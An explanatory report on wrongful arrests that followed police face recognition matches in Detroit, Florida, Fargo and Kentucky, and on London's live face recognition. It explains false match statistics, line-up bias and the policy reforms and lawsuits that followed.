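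Police did nothing with the case for five months. On 8 March 2019 a detective asked for a face search using three stills from the video. The department's intelligence unit passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

Williams's lawyers later hired Michael King, a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, to examine the search. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), he wrote that a state analyst chose one still and cropped it. The face was about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. The database held about 49 million photos, including mugshots and pictures from current and expired driving licences. Two algorithms searched it and returned 243 candidates each. The system seems to have had no meaningful similarity threshold, so each algorithm would have returned 243 candidates whoever the man in the cap was. A third search, of the FBI's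 database, returned no candidates, probably because the image was too poor.

Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb, was ninth on one list and absent from the other. The matching photo came from an expired licence. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm listed it. King calls that omission an obvious sign that the match was questionable, because if Williams had been the thief, his newer photo should have scored well too.

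The analyst rated the still "poor" and compared 13 features of the two faces. Eight were at least partly hidden, including the hairline, eyebrows, ears and chin. She judged the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair to be consistent. A supervisor, who received only the two photos and not the other candidates, approved the match four minutes later. The report sent to Detroit was labeled in capital letters as neither a positive identification nor probable cause to arrest.

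### The line-up, the warrant and the arrest

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show photos to people who had been in the shop, but Shinola didn't want to make its employees appear in court. On 30 July he arranged a photo line-up for a security consultant who worked for the shop. She hadn't been there during the theft and had seen the thief only in the video that police already had.

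The consultant brought a still from the video, compared it with six photos and picked Williams. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a match, and Bussa stood a few feet away while she chose.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. He wrote that "facial recognition came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. He didn't mention that she had never seen the thief in person, that the still was blurry or that the matching licence had expired. He also left out that police had a number plate from other thefts he linked to the same man, and that nothing connected the plate to Williams. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request. The warrant application reached the magistrate on 25 August. Neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate received the video.

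In September 2019 Detroit adopted a policy that limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The policy would have ruled out a search over stolen watches, but police didn't review existing warrants. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two daughters, aged five and two.

Detectives questioned Williams the next day and showed him the still, which he held up beside his face. In an interview in KUOW's *The computer got it wrong*, he recalled a detective saying, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too." The comparison took a few seconds, but police made it only after he had spent a night in a cell. They had never checked where he was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

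Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. The county prosecutor later apologised and said the case "should not have been issued", according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Craig called the investigation "sloppy, sloppy".

### Why a larger database returns more lookalikes

The software listed the most similar faces it could find, as it was set up to do, so the detective's remark about the computer isn't quite right.

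A system with a threshold has a false match rate, which is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold. To estimate how many wrong candidates a search will return, multiply that rate by the number of photos:

expected false candidates ≈ number of photos × false match rate

With 10 million photos and a false match rate of one in a million, a search returns ten lookalikes on average, even if the culprit isn't in the database. If the matches are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates.

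| Photos in the database | False match rate of 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 49 million | 49 | 4.9 | 0.49 |

These are numbers of photos. The number of people may be smaller, since someone with several photos in the database can appear on the list more than once. The false match rate also differs between demographic groups, so using a single rate can badly underestimate the number of lookalikes for some groups.

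Michigan's list of 243 had no such limit. If the thief wasn't in the database, taking the top 243 of 49 million photos was like setting a threshold with a false match rate of about 1 in 200,000. King calculates that even if he was, about 99.6% of the list would be wrong matches, assuming nobody appears twice. Craig once estimated that face recognition used "by itself" would misidentify people 96% of the time. He doesn't seem to have explained the figure, but it is, if anything, too low for a list like this one.

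Some photo has to come ninth in every search, so ninth place is also much less incriminating than it can sound. Williams's old photo scored higher than all but eight of about 49 million, and a detective might mistake that for a one-in-five-million coincidence.

### What the standards institute's tests show

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms for more than two decades. In 2023, King cited accuracy of up to 99.99% for the best algorithms under ideal conditions, with a database of 12 million mugshots. The best current algorithms may well be more accurate.

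But results like this usually describe searches for people who are in the database. If the person isn't in it and the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, NIST puts the false positive rate at 100%, however good the algorithm is.

The test photos are also much better than typical shop video. In a set of NIST tests from 2019, the mugshots averaged 113 pixels between the eyes, the visa photos 61 to 69 and the webcam pictures 38. The still from Shinola had 17 to 20, and King knew of no large-scale test on images that small.

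Modern algorithms need a face of a fixed size, which King estimates at 70 to 90 pixels across for commercial software. When the face is smaller, the software enlarges it by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours, which adds no information about the person's face. With less detail, two photos of the same person get a lower similarity score, until it is close to the score for strangers who look alike. No threshold then works well, because one low enough to include the culprit would also admit many lookalikes. Poor light, an angled face and a cap make this worse, and their combined effect is greater than that of any one alone.

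Michigan's system had two algorithms, one from about 2018 and the other from about 2011. King thinks the older one probably couldn't process such a poor image with any accuracy. He recommends that police software reject pictures that fall below set limits for resolution, brightness and distance between the eyes. Face recognition products usually include such a filter, but users can switch it off.

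### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that police formed in some other way. Suppose they suspect a man because he sold a stolen watch. If he is innocent, he would resemble the thief only by chance, and a witness is unlikely to pick him out of six similar faces. If a witness does pick him, police have new evidence.

A face search removes most of that protection. The software searches millions of photos for people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent suspect will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does. A witness may honestly choose him because of the same resemblance that produced the match.

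Suppose, using invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time in an ordinary line-up, a pick is six times as likely when the suspect is guilty. If they pick an innocent lookalike found by a face search 50% of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely when the suspect is guilty. Take one of the 11 candidates from the earlier example, who has a 9% chance of being the culprit. A pick in an ordinary line-up would raise this to about 38%, but a pick after a face search would raise it to only 11%.

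These numbers are for real eyewitnesses, whose memories give them information the software didn't have. The consultant in Williams's case had only the video. She repeated the analyst's comparison with less training, and she already knew there was a match. King points out that police policy didn't let detectives treat the trained analyst's opinion as an identification, so it made no sense to rely on the consultant's.

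For the line-up, Bussa used Williams's current licence photo, which neither algorithm had listed. Using this photo didn't make the consultant's choice more independent, because Williams was still the only one of the six men whom the software had picked for his looks.

Police could fill the other places in the line-up with lookalikes from the same candidate list. The suspect would then stand out less, but a real eyewitness might not be able to tell the culprit from the others. Detroit's current rules advise against using such close lookalikes. A better solution is to find other evidence against the suspect before showing anyone a line-up.

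### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

Bussa also investigated Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in July 2019 over an assault and the theft of a phone. A victim had filmed the incident, and a face search on a still from the film returned Oliver. He was then picked out of a photo line-up run by a detective who knew which man was the suspect. Oliver's arms are covered in tattoos, and according to the complaint the film clearly showed that the culprit's were not. Police therefore had evidence against the match in the same film they had used for the search, but the warrant request didn't mention it. Oliver spent three days in custody.

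Prosecutors dropped the charges about two weeks after the arrest, before the request for Williams's warrant reached the magistrate and almost five months before police arrested him. A review of Bussa's other face recognition cases at that point could have prevented his arrest.

After Williams's case became public, Craig and his deputy, James White, told the city's police oversight board that the September 2019 policy would have prevented his arrest. They were probably right, because the policy did not allow face searches for shoplifting. But the policy was still in force in February 2023, when Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff after another face search.

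Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. BridgeDetroit reports that the ACLU includes this among the visible differences between people police wrongly arrested and the suspects pictured. A photo in a police database wouldn't show the pregnancy, but the officers who came to arrest her could see it. The 2019 policy required a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match, but they only gave further opinions on the same photos.

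White, by then the police chief, announced tighter rules in August 2023, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

### The 2024 settlement

Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change in policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The city settled in June 2024 and paid him $300,000 without admitting liability. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce them until June 2028, and the police may not weaken the new protections before then.

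| Subject | What the settlement requires | What happened to Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests and warrants | Independent, reliable evidence beyond a face match, even if a witness has also picked the suspect from a line-up | Police had only the match and the line-up |
| Permission for a photo line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect | Police had no such evidence |
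| Running the line-up | Only eyewitnesses take part; an officer who doesn't know the suspect shows the photos one at a time; nobody mentions face recognition | The consultant wasn't an eyewitness and knew about the match |
| Image quality | The report must include the original picture, any edits and anything that makes the result less reliable | The warrant request didn't mention the poor image |
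| Age of the photo | The report must give the date of the matching photo and of any others of the same person in the database | The request didn't mention that the licence had expired |
| Approval | A second examiner and a supervisor approve the match; two commanding officers approve an arrest or warrant request | A timekeeping sergeant approved the request |
| Training | Detectives learn how face searches work and why they fail, and officers get yearly training on the rules | Bussa had no training in face recognition |

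The first two rules matter most because they require corroboration. The others mainly improve how the match is checked. The directive lists phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony as examples of corroborating evidence, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Detectives must attach the report on the match to any warrant request, so a prosecutor will see the probe image.

However, the report doesn't have to include the similarity score or the candidate's rank. A prosecutor reading such a report about Williams would learn that he had a newer licence photo, but not that he came ninth on one list and was missing from the other.

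Under the settlement, the police also had 180 days to audit every face search since February 2017 that had led to an arrest or a warrant by 10 August 2023. They had to record what other evidence there was in each case. If an arrest was based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, they had to notify the prosecutor. They didn't have to publish the results or tell the person they had arrested.

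### What has changed since

Detroit police ran 28 face searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, BridgeDetroit reported in April 2026. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decrease to new rules that took effect in August 2024, but searches had already fallen by then. Even if all 28 searches in 2024 took place before August, the annual rate would have been 48, about half the 2023 level. The chief's rules of August 2023 may account for some of the earlier drop.

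Searches also produce leads less often. In 2020, 60% of 115 requests resulted in a possible match. In 2025, only one of the nine searches did, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). Examiners may have become stricter about what counts as a lead, though nine searches are too few to tell. The report also lists no searches in violation of policy that year, but that is the department's own count.

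The department says it recognises the technology's "challenges" but still finds it useful for identifying suspects. In a statement quoted in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026), it described a match as a tip that can't be the basis for naming somebody as a suspect. The state police argue that without the software, examiners would have to go through images by hand, which would be slow and costly. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the drop in searches but said the number "should be zero".

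The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so their usefulness is hard to judge. The settlement requires an annual public report that evaluates the technology and counts the cases in which it helped. The department could hardly do this well without tracking the outcome of each lead.

A spokesperson said in April 2026 that the audit was finished, but the department couldn't immediately provide a summary and doesn't seem to have published one since. So the public still doesn't know how many other arrests were based on a match and a line-up.

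Detroit police can also still send search requests to the state police, as they did in Williams's case. The department says its reports to the oversight board include these searches. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, and they quoted $1,000 to produce the records. The news outlet narrowed its request and was still waiting for an answer in April.

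## Florida, North Dakota and Kentucky: when a match was supposed to be only a lead

The report that Detroit police received on Robert Williams carried a warning that the match wasn't a positive identification or grounds for arrest. Most American police policies on face recognition likewise treat a match as an investigative lead and require other evidence before an arrest.

Since April 2022, a written police order in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has described face recognition search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", not solely on the result. Police in Florence, Kentucky, reportedly had a similar policy. Officers in both places still obtained warrants for men whom the software had wrongly matched. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, also obtained a warrant for a wrongly matched woman in Tennessee, though they seem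 to have had no separate face recognition policy until March 2026.

### Robert Dillon and the photo of a screen

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach went to a McDonald's where a man had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from the amended complaint that the ACLU and a New York law firm filed for Robert Dillon in July 2026, so it reflects his side. Jacksonville Today (2026) reports that the police, on their attorney's advice, have declined to comment on the lawsuit.

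The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's security video and took two pictures of the screen with a phone. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe these pictures later served as the probe images. Police could have copied the video file instead, which would have avoided the extra glare and blur.

Officer Scott O'Connell took over the case a week later. The restaurant's manager, who had been on duty that night, told him the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times. O'Connell searched booking photos and the county's sex offender registry without success, then sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December. According to O'Connell's notes, the pictures had "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon".

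Dillon catches crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned him that afternoon. Dillon says he told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police to ask about the call. Staff at both departments told him it sounded like a hoax.

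In January 2024 the manager picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure. She was a better witness than the consultant in Detroit because she had seen the man in person. But, as in Detroit, police had built the line-up around a lookalike. And if she was right that the man was a regular, that was strong evidence against the match, because Dillon lived five hours' drive away.

O'Connell also asked for plate-reader records of Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days before and after. No reader in the county had recorded either of them. This didn't clear Dillon, because a car can miss every camera and he could have travelled in somebody else's, but it meant O'Connell's search had found no evidence that he was in the area.

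The case file has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when O'Connell requested a warrant. A judge signed it the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, which doesn't fit its own dates.)

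### Why a 93% match isn't a 93% chance

Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, such as 0 to 100 or 0 to 1,000, and a developer could change the scale without changing the order of the candidates. To turn a score into a probability, an investigator would need to know how often strangers score that high, how many photos the software searched, and how likely it is that the culprit's photo was among them.

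Let *N* be the number of photos, *f* the chance that a stranger's photo scores 93 or more, *p* the chance that the culprit is in the database, and *d* the chance that his photo scores 93 or more if it is there. An average search then finds *Nf* strangers with such a score and *pd* culprits. Over many searches, the share of these high-scoring faces that really belong to the culprit is

share = *pd* / (*pd* + *Nf*)

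The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs a face database for Florida police that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in a database of that size (*p* = 0.5) and that, if he is, the software has a 90% chance of giving his photo a score of at least 93 (*d* = 0.9). Both probabilities are invented, as are the rates in the first column.

| Chance that a stranger scores 93 or more | Strangers expected with such a score | Share of such faces that are the culprit's |
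|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.9 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.39 | 54% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.04 | 92% |

The same score of 93 could therefore mean a 1% chance or a 92% chance. A poor picture makes things worse by reducing *d*. The formula also treats everyone in the database as equally likely to have been in that McDonald's, but O'Connell knew where Dillon lived, which should have reduced the probability further.

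Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters didn't tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, what the others scored or how bad the pictures were, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked. Without that information, a "93% match" sounds nearly certain. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told CBS News that the technology "does not and cannot produce matches". The Pinellas sheriff's office, which Dillon originally sued as well, likewise said in response to the lawsuit that results are "never 'matches'".

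The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office seems to have kept using such percentages. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for a car theft in Jacksonville after what the sheriff's staff called an "85% match" and a photo line-up. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away when the car was stolen. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

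### What the warrant application left out

O'Connell repeated the 93% figure and the manager's choice in the warrant application. According to the complaint, the application left out or misdescribed most of the contrary evidence.

| What O'Connell knew | What the application said |
|---|---|
| The manager called the suspect a regular, and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Nothing about either |
| The manager was busy and didn't hear everything the man said to the girl | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
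| She saw the six photos one at a time, then all together | The line-up was "sequential" |
| Plate readers hadn't recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county | Nothing |
| Dillon denied everything and described his scar | Nothing |
| The pictures were dark, blurry photos of a screen | The pictures revealed a "93% match" |
| Department policy treated results only as leads | Nothing |

The application also described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This made the line-up look like a second, independent identification, when police had put Dillon in it because of the face recognition match.

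Omissions matter legally because a judge can only weigh what an officer writes down. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and later rulings, a warrant can be invalid if an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge and an honest application wouldn't have shown probable cause. Dillon will have to prove both. The manager's certainty is the best argument for the police, because courts often accept one eyewitness as probable cause. But her statement looks much weaker next to the word "regular" and Dillon's address.

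Three agencies agree that a face match is only a lead, but none of them accepts responsibility for applying that rule in this case. The Jacksonville Beach department said it submits all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that going ahead is "solely their decision". T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said an officer who offered only a face match as probable cause would probably get kicked out of his office. The Pinellas office said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely solely on the search, but it overlooked the line-up.

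### Angela Lipps and the search that nobody in Fargo had run

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Elizabethton, Tennessee, according to O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of a series of bank frauds. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that she faced four counts of theft and four of unauthorised use of personal information, and that she says she has never been on an aeroplane or visited North Dakota.

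Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a summary of local coverage, dates Lipps's arrest to 14 July and the dismissal to 24 December. That is 163 days, or a little over five months, though most accounts say she spent six months in jail. She spent 108 of the 163 days in Tennessee. O'Neal links that delay to Lipps's decision to contest extradition, while Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) mentions a probation matter in Tennessee. Fargo may argue that it didn't cause all of the delay, but Lipps also spent almost eight weeks in a North Dakota jail.

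Fargo police say nobody told them Lipps was in custody until 5 December, and detectives didn't properly interview her until the 19th. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the times of the frauds, and prosecutors dropped the case five days after the interview. Investigators could have asked for those records at any point, including before the arrest. Electric 94.9 reports that Lipps left jail with four cents and no coat, and that she lost her home and her car.

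For months, the public did not know who had run the search. Fargo police first said their detectives had used a tool from the state's intelligence centre, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. In March 2026 the police chief, Dave Zibolski, said the match had come from West Fargo, a separate city whose police were investigating a similar case. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that West Fargo had run the suspects' fake IDs through its own software.

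Zibolski hadn't known that West Fargo had such software, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives knew about the match but wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent the surveillance photos to the state centre. They therefore believed that state analysts had looked at the photos. Sergeant Kim made a similar mistake in San Francisco by assuming that another officer had read Denise Green's plate. When Fargo did send the images to the centre, analysts came back with other possible suspects, according to Particle.news.

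A Fargo detective had compared the match with Lipps's social media and driving licence photo before seeking charges. This only checked her face again and couldn't show that she had been in Fargo. Ground News' *North Dakota legal experts question reliability of AI facial recognition in court*, summarising a local report, says that one police department in the area thought the match was enough to charge Lipps and another didn't.

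Lipps sued Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. She is asking for $10 million on five counts, including malicious prosecution and violation of her civil rights, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and want the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from suing again on the same claims.

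Before he retired, Zibolski had defended the investigation more fully, saying that prosecutors had sought the warrant, a judge had approved it, and detectives had relied on more than the match. In mid-March he still wouldn't rule out that Lipps was involved, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. About a week later he admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps. The admission will be awkward for the city, but it doesn't settle the lawsuit, because police can investigate badly and still have probable cause.

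### The Osorio ruling in Kentucky

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned two different men (Uniting Now, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*). One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident whose old booking photo was in the database, and the other had a Facebook profile. At least one of the results had to be wrong, so Kilmer could see from them that the software makes mistakes.

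The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. It alleges that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to check. Police arrested Osorio later that year. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the decision, drawing on a Reuters report.

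Kilmer had a warrant, which would normally protect him. But Meredith saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith declined to grant him immunity at this stage.

At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Meredith hasn't found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer can appeal the decision on immunity or raise the defence again once the court has the evidence. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind them.

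The word "uncorroborated" also leaves a large gap in the ruling. Jacksonville Beach police would say that the manager corroborated the match with Dillon, and Fargo police would say that their detective corroborated the match with Lipps by looking at her photos. The ruling helps most when an officer had only a match.

In Reno, Nevada, a casino's face recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned, and Officer Richard Jager arrested Killinger. According to the amended complaint quoted by Biometric Update, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match required corroboration and there was none.

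Police can also leave the match out of a warrant application. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention face recognition. A judge who doesn't know about the match can't ask what other evidence supports it. Reid sued and later settled, so his case didn't produce a ruling on whether the affidavit was lawful.

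### How often does this happen?

*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation from January 2025, is the broadest look at police practice. The reporters reviewed documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own policy. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

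This shows that officers often ignore the lead-only rule, but 15 out of 23 is a share of departments, and a department counts the same whether it made one such arrest or hundreds. The 23 also weren't a random sample, because many departments keep no usable records, and those may be stricter or more careless than the rest. Some of the people arrested without independent evidence were presumably guilty.

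In June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States, up from the eight that the Post had reported 17 months earlier. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) names the ten states whose police made the mistakes. Kentucky isn't among them, so the count seems to leave out Osorio. News4JAX (2026) attributes a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers, but their complaint gives 15.

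Cases can take years to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. The rise from eight known cases to 15 therefore doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Some people may also have pleaded guilty, or never found out that a face search had led police to them.

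Neither the Post nor the ACLU can say how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests made after face matches, but only 0.015% of 100,000. Since 15 is a minimum, the true rate for either total is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### Is it only bad investigation?

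Police often reply that face recognition solves many cases and that wrongful arrests are failures of investigation. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, made the second argument to News4JAX, saying investigators can avoid such arrests by applying proper standards before seeking a warrant.

The first claim is plausible but hard to check. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Zibolski described the Fargo frauds as the work of an organised group that trains people, almost all women, to make fraudulent withdrawals. If the culprits come from far away, nobody in Fargo is likely to recognise them, and a face search may be the only way to get a name. But a count of solved cases would need to be compared with the number of failed leads and wrongful arrests.

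The second claim is largely right about these cases. Bank records cleared Lipps, and Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank. O'Connell had most of the evidence in Dillon's favour before he asked for a warrant, and he had more than six months to consider it.

But the software also changes the kind of mistake that investigators can make. Without a search of a huge database, police in Fargo would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Tennessee. A resemblance may be all that connects such a suspect to the crime, and it can also persuade a witness or a detective.

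The lead-only rule doesn't deal with this well. The Jacksonville Beach order barred officers from relying "solely" on a search but didn't specify what else they needed. A photo line-up built around the match technically satisfies that wording, and so does the officer's own comparison of the two pictures. The order didn't require O'Connell to look for evidence against the match, or to tell the prosecutor and the judge about the evidence he had found.

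The rule is also hardest to follow in the cases where police most want the software. Officers tend to run a face search when they have no other leads, so they often have nothing on file to corroborate the match. If they find no corroboration afterwards, the rule requires them to leave the case unsolved, even though they have a name and a face that looks right.

A lead can also turn into an identification as it passes from one person to the next. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator wrote to Maryland police that face recognition software had "suggested" her. In the next sentence of the memo, quoted in a letter published by the ACLU (2026), the investigator wrote that comparing her arrest photos with the bank's pictures "resulted in the identification". In Florida, Walters's "93% match" went from an email into O'Connell's notes and then into the warrant application. Prosecutors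 and judges are supposed to be an outside check, but their approval adds very little if they see only this summary.

Officers may also face few consequences for breaking the rule. According to Dillon's complaint, the Jacksonville Beach department didn't investigate what had gone wrong, retrain its officers or revise its order. It promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges.

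Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after Zibolski admitted errors, still calls a match a lead but adds steps that somebody can check. A supervisor must approve each search beforehand. Officers may send pictures only to approved intelligence centres, not to another police force, which would have ruled out the West Fargo search. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the supervisor and investigator must make sure that independent evidence supports the match. The department should also audit its searches, including a monthly review of case outcomes.

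These steps might well have stopped the case against Lipps, especially if a supervisor had asked for evidence that she had been in North Dakota. But the policy sets no minimum picture quality and doesn't require officers to report evidence against the match. It lists phone data and bank records among the ways to confirm an identity, and either could have cleared Lipps. It also lists a "review of open social media accounts", which is close to what the Fargo detective did before charging her.

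## London: live face recognition in the street

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live face recognition since 2016, at first in trials and from January 2020 as a regular tool. With this technology, officers are usually within sight of the person when an alert arrives and can walk over and ask who they are, whereas Angela Lipps was in Tennessee when police in Fargo decided that she had defrauded banks in North Dakota.

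### From the watchlist to the conversation

The Met's current policy dates from 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026), two High Court judges who had to decide whether it was lawful, describe how it works in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

An officer applies on a form to use the cameras, and an authorising officer decides. The policy allows three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations around large events and critical infrastructure, and at places where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on three years of crime records. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local police area.

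Police then compile the watchlist, which for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of crimes common there, suspects in serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under court orders restricting what they may do. The average list had 15,537 entries between September 2024 and May 2025, according to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that took part in the case.

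Officers set up the cameras, often on a marked van, and put up signs. Since 25 July 2024 the threshold for an alert has been a similarity score of 0.64.

Trained officers then compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach, much as the British Transport Police do. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but the policy's "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. An alert alone isn't enough for an arrest, search or detention, so officers should make further enquiries first. But if a person is uncooperative, an officer may detain them immediately and check afterwards if the officer honestly believes this is necessary.

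If a face triggers no alert, the software deletes its template and blurs the face in the footage officers see. The Met deletes the footage within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours.

### Ten false alerts in 3.1 million faces

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report seems to be the one for September 2024 to September 2025, which the force summarised in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new* (2025). In 203 deployments that year, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of which the Met counts as false. Officers made 962 arrests.

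| Ten false alerts divided by | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,147,436 faces | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 | How often a scanned face sets off a false alert |
| 2,077 alerts | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 | How often an alert is false |

The force publicises the first figure. The second is about 1,500 times as large but still very low. An officer who receives an alert in London has far better reason to believe it than a dispatcher in Roseville, where 71% of alerts were wrong.

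In April 2026 the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts "last year", two more than in the annual report (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). The court also heard that there were 12 between 1 January and 10 October 2025, so the two extra errors probably happened just after the period the annual report covers.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) correctly objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Those alerts were not necessarily errors, because the watchlists include people under court orders whom police want to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three breaking their conditions. The other 27 stops count as successes in the error figures, although those people seem to have been doing nothing wrong.

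Officers didn't stop four of the ten people in the false alerts, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten. If officers didn't stop the four because they could see a difference between the pictures, they caught 40% of the errors by comparing pictures and the rest through a short conversation. But some of the four may have disappeared into the crowd, and ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

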